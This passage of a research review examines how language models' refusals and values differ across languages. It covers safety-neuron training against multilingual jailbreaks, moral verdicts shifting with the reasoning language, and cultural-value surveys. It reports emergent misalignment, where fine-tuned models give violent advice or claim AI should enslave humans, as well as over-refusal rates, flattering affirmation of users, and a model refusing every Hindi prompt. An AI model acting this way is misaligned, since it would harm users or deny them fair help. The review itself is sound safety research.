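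| | Gemma 2 | Qwen 3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.9% | 19.9% | 31.5% |
| Safety neurons, English examples only | 23.5% | 21.7% | 11.0% |
| Random neurons, all languages | 5.1% | 19.5% | 13.1% |
| Safety neurons, all languages | 1.6% | 8.8% | 2.2% |

Training the safety neurons worked much better than training the same number of random ones. Training on English examples alone helped Llama but made Gemma less safe, so refusal learned in English doesn't automatically transfer to other languages through these neurons.

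But they can carry it to a language left out of the training. When Zhang and colleagues left out Bengali, the success rate of attacks on Llama in Bengali still fell from 66% to 13% on one set of requests and from 73% to 15% on another.

This doesn't settle whether the models had missed the harm or failed to act on it. The training examples pair translated requests with refusals, so they could teach a model to recognise harm in Bengali, to refuse once it has recognised it, or both.

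### Shared safety pathways

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, argue that studying single neurons is too narrow because a refusal depends on many layers working together. They linked two safety neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair tended to be active together on harmful requests but not on harmless ones, or if changing the earlier neuron changed the later one. These links make up a language's safety pathways, and the shared pathways are those it has in common with English. The neurons they studied are in the feedforward part of each layer, which processes each token separately, so they don't overlap with those of Zhang and colleagues.

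To test the pathways, they replaced the neurons' activity with its average on harmless requests. The table shows the resulting attack success rates in languages other than English.

| | Llama 3.1, AdvBench-x | Llama 3.1, MultiJail | Qwen 3, AdvBench-x | Qwen 3, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 31% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| Random pathways, as many as the shared ones | 31% | 41% | 32% | 44% |
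| Shared pathways | 53% | 54% | 92% | 79% |
| All of the language's safety pathways | 60% | 61% | 83% | 77% |

The shared pathways matter to refusals in both models. But in Qwen, disabling them alone did more damage than disabling the full set, which includes them. The effects of separate pathways evidently don't just add up, so these figures can't show what share of a language's refusals depends on English.

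Miao and colleagues also give an example of a model that answers a general-knowledge question correctly and then complies with a harmful request in the same language. They infer that the harmful request does not reach the model's refusal pathways. This is possible, but a model can answer a simple question in a language and still misunderstand a longer request.

They then trained only the neurons in the English safety pathways, between 0.46% and 0.71% of each model's parameters, on harmful requests in several languages. In Swahili, Llama's attack success rate fell from 48.6% to 1.4% on AdvBench-x and from 37.8% to 5.7% on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues' method, which trains the English safety neurons, reduced the rate to 4.6% on AdvBench-x and 8.7% on MultiJail.

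The choice of pathways mattered in all three models. On MultiJail, training the safety pathways gave attack success rates of 2.5% in Gemma, 5.0% in Llama and 8.3% in Qwen 3, compared with 9.6%, 9.0% and 26.9% after training the same number of random pathways. But the method clearly beat LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters without looking for safety neurons, only in Qwen. LoRA's rates were 2.5% in Gemma, 5.9% in Llama and 24.9% in Qwen. Using only English examples again worked less well, with a rate of 23.4% in Qwen.

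The training didn't make the models refuse far more often in general. On XSTest, needless refusals fell from 0.8% to 0.4% in Gemma and from 6.4% to 4.0% in Llama, but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen. Miao and colleagues don't break these figures down by language, so needless refusals could have risen more in Swahili or Bengali.

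## Does a model express the same values in every language?

Most conversations with a chatbot contain nothing to refuse, but the model still expresses values in them, for example when it praises a business plan instead of listing its weaknesses, or takes a side in a family quarrel. Researchers study these values either by labelling real conversations or by putting the same question to a model in several languages. Real conversations show what users get, but people who write in different languages ask about different things, which makes it hard to separate the effect of language from the effect of topic. Translated questions avoid that problem, though a bad translation can change the question.

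### Claude's answers in 20 languages

The best evidence from real conversations is Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations from Claude.ai in which the user had given Claude a subjective task. It drew equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on the site, which gave about 5,000 conversations for each pairing. The analysis went as follows:

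1. Take the 3,307 values that Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, had found in the answers of earlier Claude models, and group those with similar meanings by hand into 339.
2. Have a Claude model mark each of the 339 values as present or absent in Claude's side of every conversation. The same model also records the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.
3. Adjust for differences in task, topic and user values.
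4. Find which values tend to appear together, and summarise them as positions on a few axes.

An invented example shows why the third step matters. Suppose that in both Hindi and Russian, Claude expresses warmth in 60% of conversations about relationships and 20% of those about business. If half of the Hindi conversations but only a fifth of the Russian ones are about relationships, and the rest are about business, Claude will express warmth in 40% of Hindi conversations and 28% of Russian ones. Comparing only conversations on the same topic removes this difference.

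After these adjustments, differences between languages remained on all four axes.

| Axis | Values at the first end | Values at the second end | Languages nearest the first end | Languages nearest the second end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | accommodation, respect for preferences | responsible guidance, harm reduction | Arabic | English |
| Warmth–rigour | encouragement, positive framing | accuracy, transparency | Hindi, Arabic | English, Russian |
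| Depth–brevity | nuance, critical thinking | brevity, compliance | English | Arabic |
| Candour–execution | honesty, intellectual humility | results, optimisation | Dutch | Indonesian |

Claude's responses differed most between languages on the warmth–rigour and candour–execution axes. In Hindi and Arabic, Claude used more polite language and humour and more often affirmed the user's ideas. In English and Russian, it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. Anthropic points out that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could form different impressions of its quality.

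The four axes capture only 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the adjustments, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*. Most of the differences between answers therefore fall outside these axes. A lean on an axis is also an average, so it may be hard to notice in a single conversation. For example, Opus 4.7 sits 0.24 standard deviations towards caution and Sonnet 4.6 sits 0.14 towards deference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Opus 4.7 conversation would be more cautious than a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

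A more serious limitation is that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models in the study, labelled the answers. If it takes ordinary politeness in Hindi for warmth but reads the Russian equivalent as neutral, the results will differ even if the answers were equally warm. Anthropic reviewed labels by hand and tested the method on 800 conversations translated into eight languages, but doesn't rule out some remaining bias.

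That caution is justified because models judge values more accurately in some languages than in others. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), GPT-5.2's accuracy differed by 26 percentage points between its best and worst languages. Claude Opus 4.6's gap was just under 12 points, which could still be enough to distort a comparison between languages.

Anthropic doesn't know what causes the differences. Claude has more training data in some languages than in others, and the data may also include more professional writing in one language and more casual writing in another. Claude might also be following each language's conversational habits. Plentiful training data doesn't seem to remove the differences entirely, since *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports systematic variation in Sonnet 4.6 among six well-resourced European languages.

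### The language of the question and the language of reasoning

When a user switches from English to Chinese, a model that reasons in writing usually switches its reasoning to Chinese too, and either change could affect the answer. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the question language and the reasoning language separately in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*.

One dilemma used by Li and colleagues concerns wealthy parents whose son has been dating a recovering addict for six months. The woman is pregnant, and the parents refuse to support her financially unless she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents when it read the story and reasoned in English, but supported them when it did both in Chinese. To find out which change mattered, the researchers added two conditions in which the model read the story in one language and reasoned in the other.

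| | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | against the parents | for the parents |
| Story in Chinese | against the parents | for the parents |

In this case, the verdict depends only on the language of reasoning. To see how general this is, Li and colleagues used 847 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection. They tested 13 models, nine of them in all four conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, for example, could not be tested in all four because they did not reason in Chinese even when instructed to.

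For each condition they calculated *Y*, the percentage of dilemmas in which the model judged that the person telling the story had done wrong. With the story's language first and the reasoning language second, the two effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|Y_{EC} - Y_{EE}| + |Y_{CC} - Y_{CE}|\bigr)$$

$$\Delta_{\text{input}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(|Y_{CE} - Y_{EE}| + |Y_{CC} - Y_{EC}|\bigr)$$

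where *E* is English and *C* is Chinese. Baidu's model Ernie is the extreme case. On the Reddit dilemmas it found fault in 54.9% of English stories when reasoning in English and 33.7% when reasoning in Chinese. For Chinese stories the figures were 57.4% and 30.9%. The effect of reasoning language is therefore (21.2 + 26.5) / 2, or about 24 points, while the effect of the story's language is (2.5 + 2.8) / 2, or less than 3 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, both effects were below 3 points.

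Li and colleagues report that on the Reddit dilemmas, changing the reasoning language produced an average shift of 7.2 points across the nine models, while changing the input language produced a shift of 3.5. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.9 and 3.3. Models were usually more lenient when they reasoned in Chinese.

These averages don't quite match the paper's verdict rates. Applying the formulas to the rates listed for each model gives 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit dilemmas, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese ones. The language of reasoning still has the larger effect in both sets, but "twice as large" is only approximate.

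On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the story's language reversed an average of 18.3% of individual verdicts, and changing the reasoning language reversed 17.8%. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. Many of the reversals from changing the story's language cancel out in the average verdict, because some stories got harsher verdicts and others milder ones. But when models switched from English to Chinese reasoning on the Reddit dilemmas, about two thirds of the reversals went from blame to no blame. The reasoning language therefore seems to change how strict a model is overall, while the story's language changes how it judges particular cases.

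The wording of the instructions may also matter. To get Chinese reasoning, Li and colleagues told each model that it was a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese, which could lead the model to play a role. Ernie's results suggest this happens. When told to reason in English about the Chinese dilemmas, it never did, yet its rate of harsh verdicts rose from 31.5% to 43.6%. Among the six models that nearly always obeyed the instruction, the gap was smaller, at 5.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for input language.

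Role play is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In a small test on 30 dilemmas, Li and colleagues told three models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English. This removed only 12% to 33% of the reversals. The length of the reasoning might also contribute. The Chinese reasoning had about a quarter as many characters as the English, and shorter reasoning tended to go with milder verdicts. But Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, so it is hard to know how much less the models reasoned in Chinese.

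The experiment controls the language a model writes in but doesn't measure what happens inside the model. The model might represent the dilemma in much the same way in both languages and diverge as it writes, but several other mechanisms would also fit the results.

### Do the reasons change along with the verdicts?

A model could reach a different verdict in Chinese because it gives weight to different moral concerns or because it applies the same ones less strictly. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues had five models rate how prominent six moral concerns were in each story: harm, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They then calculated how much each concern increased the harshness of a model's verdict, and ranked the concerns.

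The rankings stayed much the same across language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently in Chinese. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusals. Models could often tell harmful requests from harmless ones in a low-resource language but refused less often.

Some individual cases look more like a change of priorities. In one Reddit dilemma, a couple took in relatives who had lost their flat because of medical debts, then asked them to stop showering together. With English throughout, the verdict was that the hosts had imposed a needless rule on people under great stress. With Chinese throughout, the verdict was that homeowners may set basic rules and that shared showers can be awkward in Chinese families. But Li and colleagues chose this case because the moral concerns shifted so much,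 so it isn't typical.

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that verdicts vary more than the reasoning behind them. They tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and in a later revision included models from 2026. They had another model identify the ethical theories behind the explanations given by the most accurate model, a version of Qwen 3.5. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, was the most common theory in every language except Hindi, where appeals to duty came first. An expert checked the labels on 40 explanations in English and Hindi and mostly agreed with them.

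Other results from Farid and colleagues suggest that models' priorities may be stable across fewer languages than Li and colleagues' figures imply. They measured how words in a scenario associated with five moral concerns predicted whether models would call an action permissible. In English, Chinese and Russian, words about care and fairness made approval more likely, and words about loyalty, authority and sanctity made it less likely. But in Hindi, words about loyalty made approval more likely, and in Spanish, words about authority did. Li and colleagues compared only English and Chinese, which may happen to agree.

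Farid and colleagues translated their word lists from English, so the unusual patterns in Hindi and Spanish might partly reflect words that have different associations in those languages.

Models' political opinions also seem to shift between languages without changing completely. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), models answered political questions in 14 languages while playing people of different ideologies. Changing the language often moved their scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a political compass, which has one axis for economic views and another for views on authority. But the ideologies usually kept their positions relative to each other, so a model playing a left-wing libertarian still looked like one in every language.

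### Translation, answer format and chance

Differences like these can appear even if a model's values are the same in every language. Li and colleagues checked for translation effects by replacing their machine-translated Chinese stories with versions from Google Translate. In the eight models that completed the test, reasoning language still had a larger effect (7.8 points) than input language (3.4 points). But the overall shift towards leniency between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions fell from 5.6 points to 2.6. That drop could be due to chance, but it shows that the size of a language effect can be uncertain when only one translation is used.

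Collecting dilemmas and human judgments separately in each language avoids the need for translation. Farid and colleagues used UniMoral, an existing collection built this way, and scored models by how well they matched the local judgments, with 1 being a perfect match. The models scored 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Bad translation can't explain these differences, but they may reflect weaker comprehension rather than different values, since a model that understands Hindi less well will also misjudge more Hindi dilemmas.

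The format of the answer can matter as much as the language. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) used questions from the European Values Study, a large opinion survey that professional researchers had translated into Czech, English, French, German, Norwegian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish. Each question has five possible answers, usually ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The paper tested every question with the answers in all 120 possible orders, with letters or numbers as labels, and with three different endings to the prompt, which makes 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages.

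Most of the more than 30 models answered too inconsistently to analyse. Only seven gave their most common answer more than 40% of the time, where random guessing would give 20%. The most consistent, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, averaged 59%. Asking such a model each question once per language would therefore produce many differences that had nothing to do with language.

To isolate the effect of language, Labat and colleagues measured how much knowing the language reduces uncertainty about the answer:

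$$I(R;L) = H(R) - H(R \mid L)$$

Here *H*(*R*) is the uncertainty about the response over all versions, in bits, and *H*(*R* | *L*) is what remains once the language is known. A model that always agrees in four languages and always disagrees in the other four has language-specific opinions. Its answers have 1 bit of uncertainty overall and none once the language is known, so *I* is 1. A model that agrees half the time in every language is only inconsistent. Its answers also have 1 bit of uncertainty, but knowing the language doesn't reduce it, so *I* is 0.

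With the answers grouped into agree, neutral and disagree, language scored between 0.19 and 0.35 bits across the seven models. That is roughly a sixth to a third of the models' total uncertainty, so most of the inconsistency came from something other than language. The order of the answer options scored about the same, at 0.21 to 0.26 bits. Labat and colleagues treat language as the more informative factor because there are only eight languages but 120 orders, and language scores higher in every model once they adjust for this.

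All seven of those models date from 2024. Some newer models are much more consistent across languages, at least on concrete policy questions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models in German, French, Italian and Romansh on questions from Swiss popular votes. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 97.9% of the votes and Claude on 93.8%, compared with 58.3% for Llama and 50.0% for Mistral.

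Mistral voted yes on 17% of the questions in German and 82% in Romansh, a language with very little training text. But the 82% excludes the 42% of Romansh questions that it refused to answer, and counting every refusal as a no would lower the figure to about 48%. The comparison involved 48 tests between pairs of languages across eight models, enough for a few to look significant by chance. After a correction for this, only Llama and Mistral showed reliable language effects.

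*Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) reports a similar result for English and Chinese. GPT and DeepSeek each showed significant differences between the two languages on two cultural dimensions, such as how far a society plans for the long term, but most models showed none on most dimensions. These results limit how large any undetected difference is likely to be, but they don't prove that the values are identical.

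### Which values stay the same?

Whether models give the same answer in every language depends heavily on the question. In Labat and colleagues' survey, all seven models disagreed, in all eight languages, with the statement that employers should favour men over women when jobs are scarce. They also almost always agreed that gay couples make equally good parents and that taxes should go towards preventing pollution.

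They were much less consistent about work and family. When asked whether work should take priority over spare time, the large Llama model mostly agreed in two languages, mostly disagreed in three and was mostly neutral in the other three. Answers also differed by language on whether people need a job to develop their talents, whether having children is a duty to society, and whether adult children must care for sick parents.

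Labat and colleagues suggest that preference training could explain the difference. Developers train chatbots to avoid discrimination and other harm, so a model may have learned firm answers on sexism but not on leisure. If so, preference training has made some values consistent across languages, while others still depend on the text the model learned from in each language. This is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the same models' answers to each question before and after preference training. The models' answers also differed by language on whether employers should favour their own country's citizens, even though that is a form of discrimination too.

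Agreement across eight European languages may not extend to languages from other parts of the world. A small test from March 2026, *Do frontier LLMs still express different values in different languages?*, covered two sizes of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four languages, including Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Each model rated topics from 0 to 100 by how important and positive they are for society, 20 times per language.

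Ratings of democracy, free speech and gender equality were fairly stable across languages, while ratings on sexuality and religion varied more. With Arabic prompts, the models tended to rate homosexuality, premarital sex and abortion lower, and Islam, Christianity and religion in general higher. The two larger models varied more between languages than the two smaller ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

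Repeating each question 20 times reduces sampling noise but doesn't fix problems with the wording. "Important and positive" combines two judgments, and someone could think religion is very important to a society without thinking it is good. A model answering in Arabic may also interpret "society" as an Arab society, so a higher score for Islam would reflect its description of that society rather than a change in its own values.

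Sonnet 4.6's average is misleading. The model looked very consistent because it rated nearly every topic between 60 and 70 in the other languages, but every one of the 20 times it was asked in Hindi, it refused to answer.

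## Are values represented in a form all languages share, and does it favour English-speaking cultures?

If a model judges a family quarrel differently in English and Chinese, it might have two representations of fairness, or one that it applies differently. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which, so researchers have looked inside models for representations of values such as fairness, much as others looked for the refusal direction. Even if all languages share one representation, it may favour English-speaking cultures, because most of the training text is in English.

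### Seven values in 16 languages

*Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports the widest search, though the models it covered are now old. The researchers looked for seven concepts: commonsense morality, duty, utilitarianism, fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness. They compared Llama 2, trained mostly on English, with early Qwen models, trained mostly on Chinese and English, and BLOOMZ, whose training text was spread more evenly across languages.

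For each concept, the researchers took pairs of contrasting English texts, such as a harmless instruction and a harmful one, and used Google Translate to translate them into 15 other languages. They then computed a vector for each concept in each language, in much the same way as the refusal direction is computed.

To check a vector, they took new pairs and counted how often the positive text scored higher along it. Even the smallest models were right at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, in every language known to be in their training text. The lowest score was for Chichewa, which made up 0.00007% of BLOOMZ's training text. The largest BLOOMZ model scored above 81% in ten of its twelve languages.

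The models could distinguish the two sides of a value in many languages, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. In Llama 2, the English vectors differed from those of the other languages, which resembled one another. This seems inconsistent with a model that turns everything into English first. In BLOOMZ, the outliers were the four languages with the least text: Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa, though Tamil and Telugu, which belong to the same family, had very similar vectors.

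Differences in the amount of training text can hide the link between how closely two languages are related and how similar their vectors are. Across all pairs of languages in the smallest Llama 2, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.04. When they compared only pairs with similar amounts of training text, the correlation averaged 0.77.

They also tested whether one language's vector works in another. They used the vector from language *a* to sort pairs in language *b*, then subtracted the accuracy of *b*'s own vector:

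$$T_{a \to b} = \text{Acc}_{a \to b} - \text{Acc}_b$$

Transfer counts as successful if the result is zero or more. In Llama 2 and Qwen, concepts transferred from the dominant languages to the others but rarely in the other direction. In BLOOMZ, they transferred both ways, except for languages with very little training text. Xu and colleagues therefore attribute the one-way pattern to the uneven amounts of training data across languages.

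Part of the pattern comes from the measure. If the English vector sorts 90% of English pairs correctly and the Swahili vector sorts 70% of Swahili pairs, the English vector needs only 70% in Swahili to count as a success, while the Swahili vector needs 90% in English. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this problem but report that differences in accuracy don't fully explain the result. The pattern also resembles that in the RefusEU experiments, where safety training transferred better from English than into it. The most likely reason in both cases is that a model represents a concept more clearly in the language most common in its training data.

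Finally, they tested whether the vectors control behaviour. Adjusting Llama 2 along the English harmfulness vector changed how often it refused in 11 other languages nearly as much as using each language's own vector, even though the English vector was unlike the others. Joad and colleagues later found a similar pattern for different kinds of refusal. But this test covered only harmfulness, so it doesn't show that a fairness vector from English would change what a model treats as fair in Tamil.

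The study is also limited because its translated texts kept their English labels, so a model that judged fairness as Tamil speakers do, rather than as the English annotators did, would score lower. Xu and colleagues found that models can recognise, in many languages, a distinction drawn in English. They deliberately set cultural differences aside, and note that some cultures see duty as individual responsibility while others stress obligations to society.

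### Moral directions in newer models

More recent work has tested for a causal effect with other values, though in English. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and found a separate direction for each. The directions appeared during pretraining, and later training changed some of them. Adding a direction to a model's vectors shifted its moral judgements in the expected way.

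*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared such directions with one another in three small open models. The average cosine between six moral directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 between directions built the same way for non-moral concepts. This suggests that the models represent the moral concerns as related but distinct. The theory also predicts two clusters, one for concerns that protect individuals and one for those that bind groups together. The paper found no sign of these clusters, but with only six directions the test was too weak to rule them out.

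Both studies built their directions from English texts. Yu and colleagues checked theirs against English posts on Reddit, and Reblitz-Richardson used English sentences written by Claude. The studies therefore don't show whether other languages share these directions. This matters because Farid and colleagues found that words about loyalty made models more likely to approve of an action in Hindi and less likely in English. A model could produce that difference with two unrelated loyalty directions, which would mean that it lacks a shared concept of loyalty, or with one shared direction that counts in favour of an action in Hindi and against it in English.

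### One assistant or several?

A chatbot's values also depend on the character it plays. Developers train it to be a helpful assistant, but it can take on other roles. Researchers can compute a direction in the model's activations from the average role to the ordinary assistant. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* computes this direction separately in 31 languages for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3.

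| Assistant direction from | Cosine with the English direction |
|---|---|
| English, repeated | 0.969 |
| Spanish | 0.911 |
| High-resource languages (average) | 0.846 |
| Medium-resource languages (average) | 0.777 |
| Chinese | 0.621 |
| Low-resource languages (average) | 0.577 |
| Swahili | 0.378 |

Noise can't account for the low Swahili figure. Two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886 with each other, and correcting for noise in both languages would raise 0.378 only to about 0.41. Translation errors are harder to rule out, since GPT-5.6 Sol produced the translations and nobody checked them by hand.

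Even so, the directions have something in common. A method for describing them in words ranked "recommendations" or "policies" first in 26 of the languages. Pushing the model away from the assistant also made it more harmful whichever direction the researchers used. A language's own direction raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English one.

Chinese is an exception to the link with resource level. It makes up a large part of Qwen's training data, yet its assistant direction is unusually far from the English one. The paper suggests that Qwen's Chinese assistant may have a habit of following rules on politically sensitive topics that the English one lacks. This is a guess, but it shows how a developer's choices could give a model a somewhat different character in one language.

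### Teaching bad behaviour in English

If a model has one character that all its languages share, damaging that character in one language should also affect the model's behaviour in the others. Researchers can test this with emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. In the original case, after fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o sometimes gave violent advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans in reply to questions unrelated to code.

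Fine-tuning on harmful text, such as bad medical advice, causes more misalignment than fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on harmful text gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 18% to 39% of the time. The version fine-tuned on insecure code did so 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent.

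In *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment*, Da Matta, Adesina and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a family of small multilingual models with 3.35 billion parameters, on insecure text in English, then tested the models in English, Portuguese, Turkish, Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Hausa and Yoruba. Misalignment spread to all eight languages, but unevenly. The team also found what appears to be a shared misalignment direction, and the spread was strongest in languages whose internal representations overlapped most with it. The abstract gives no rates for individual languages, so the size of the differences is unclear. *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026), published by Cohere, which developed the models, describes the variation between pairs of languages as significant.

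The models learned the bad behaviour only in English, so whatever changed must also influence their answers in Hausa and Yoruba. This is better evidence of a shared character than similar answers would be, but it only shows transfer from English. If the other languages depend on English more than English depends on them, as with the value concepts that Xu and colleagues studied, the same training in Yoruba might barely change the English answers. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* cites a related result by Kim and Kang, who found that directions for an "evil" persona transfer better from high-resource to low-resource languages.

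Some of the effect may have little to do with character. Hawkins and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning raised compliance with adversarial requests fourfold in some settings, and that the result depended on the languages used for both training and testing. Fine-tuning the same Tiny Aya models on an English dataset of good advice would show how much of the spread comes from fine-tuning in general.

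Emergent misalignment itself is also disputed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found that the results depended heavily on details of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but differences in answer length explained most of this effect. The paper also found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. The shared direction in Tiny Aya might therefore be less stable in other models or with other data.

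### Do answers in a language match its speakers' values?

If a model represents values in a form that all languages share, those values could be any culture's. To find out whose they are, researchers ask the model survey questions and compare its answers with those of real populations. Most use the World Values Survey, which has asked people in dozens of countries about morality, religion, family and politics.

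Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, gave survey questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The questions ask how far acts such as tax cheating, divorce or abortion can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The researchers asked the model each question ten times in every language the survey had used, and averaged the answers. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by how many people had taken the survey in each language.

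They then measured how far apart two countries are morally, first in the survey and then in the model's answers:

$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_{a,i} - x_{b,i})^2}$$

where $x_{a,i}$ is country *a*'s average answer to question *i*. Suppose that people in one country score three acts at 8, 7 and 2, and people in another score them at 2, 3 and 2. The distance is 4.2. If the model gives 8, 7 and 1 in the first country's language and 6, 6 and 1 in the second's, its answers still vary by language, but the distance has shrunk to 1.3.

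Broadly, the model's answers differed substantially between languages, but the differences didn't follow language families. The answers matched surveys best for English-speaking and Western European countries. Western and non-Western countries were closer together in the model's answers than in the surveys, while distances within each group stayed about the same or grew slightly. A model's answers can therefore vary by language without reproducing the differences between the nations that speak those languages.

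The pattern depended on the topic:

- On cheating, bribery and fare dodging, the model condemned nearly everything in every language, more strongly than people do.
- On divorce, abortion, homosexuality and other personal matters, its answers clustered around those of Western countries.
- On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, it was more accepting than people in non-Western countries.
- On political violence, its answers varied more between countries than people's did.

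The paper describes the model as more restrictive on personal matters than non-Western populations, which is hard to reconcile with the model's answers clustering around more permissive Western answers. The method also can't distinguish between countries that share a language, since someone writing in Spanish could be in Spain or Mexico.

Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, put 63 questions to ten models in 11 languages. The answers changed with the language, but all ten models stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Only one of those countries is English-speaking. The models were neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance. Their neutrality may explain part of this odd grouping, because a model that often picks the middle of a scale will look closest to populations whose answers average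 near the middle.

Asking a model to answer from a particular country's perspective brought its answers closer to that country's values than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

### Advice about family and work

People rarely ask chatbots anything like a survey question. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) instead posed as users from ten countries and asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a career that the user's parents oppose. Two other models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first). Jeripity Venkata then compared the scores with answers to related World Values Survey questions, converted to the same scale.

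On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. Among countries, it was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85. Among topics, it was largest for arranged marriage and women's careers after marriage, at about 1.8 each. On whether to challenge a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the surveys suggest.

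Japan was the exception, with advice 0.43 points less individualist than the survey answers. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan. Part of this could be arithmetic. Japan has the highest survey score of the ten countries, at 4.07, and Nigeria the lowest, at 1.94. A model whose advice scored 3.7 for every user would be 1.76 points too individualist for Nigeria and 0.37 points too group-minded for Japan, which is close to the reported gaps. (It would not fit India, where the actual gap was only half as large as this would predict.)

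The 0.76 is also inexact, because advice and survey answers have no natural common scale. For example, one dilemma about an unhappy marriage is matched with a survey question on whether divorce is justifiable, but someone can think divorce is justifiable and still advise a friend to wait. Differences between topics or models are more reliable than the overall figure.

To separate language from nationality, the audit included prompts that named the user's country, some in English and some in the local language. With the country held fixed, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more group-minded and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and had no clear effect on GPT-5.4's. These differences are small. Naming the country seemed to matter more, as Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also found.

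### From English-like geometry to Anglophone values

These results may be related to the English words that appear in the middle layers. If a model processes a Hindi question in a space biased towards English, its answer might also reflect an English speaker's judgement. Wendler and colleagues raised this possibility for Llama 2, and it would explain why advice in Hindi sounds Western.

But a concept can lie near an English word without including an Anglophone judgement. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the logit lens decoded the vector (3, 0, 4) as "flower", and changing the last coordinate made no difference. Suppose the first coordinate stands for arranged marriage and the last for approval. The logit lens would then decode (3, 0, 4) and (3, 0, −4) as the same English phrase, although the first represents approval and the second condemnation. It therefore can't show whether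 the model's representation includes approval or disapproval of the thing a word refers to.

The survey results also fit the idea poorly. If the English lean were the main cause, models' values should cluster around English-speaking countries, and models from outside the English-speaking world should differ. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté found that models leaned towards Germany, the Netherlands and Japan as well as the United States, and that a model's origin made little difference. Preference training could produce this pattern even if models' internal representations did not lean towards English, since many developers reward similar answers on tolerance and discrimination. So could the training text, if it contains more from wealthy countries in every language.

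Li and colleagues, however, found that models judged the same Chinese stories more harshly when they reasoned in English than in Chinese, so working in English can change a model's judgements. But the models reasoned in writing, and their middle layers may not behave the same way. A better test would compare models that had the same preference training but different amounts of English in pretraining, and check whether those with more English-like representations also give survey answers closer to those of people in English-speaking countries. Until someone runs this test, English-like geometry is weak evidence of Anglophone values. The evidence that models often favour Western values comes from their answers.

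Knowledge of a culture is a separate matter. Zhang, Liao and Feng found in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Cultural Knowledge* that when a model learns a new language, knowledge about local culture passes unevenly between that language and English. A model might therefore know more about Hindu weddings in Hindi than in English, yet give the same advice in both.

### Should a model's values vary by language?

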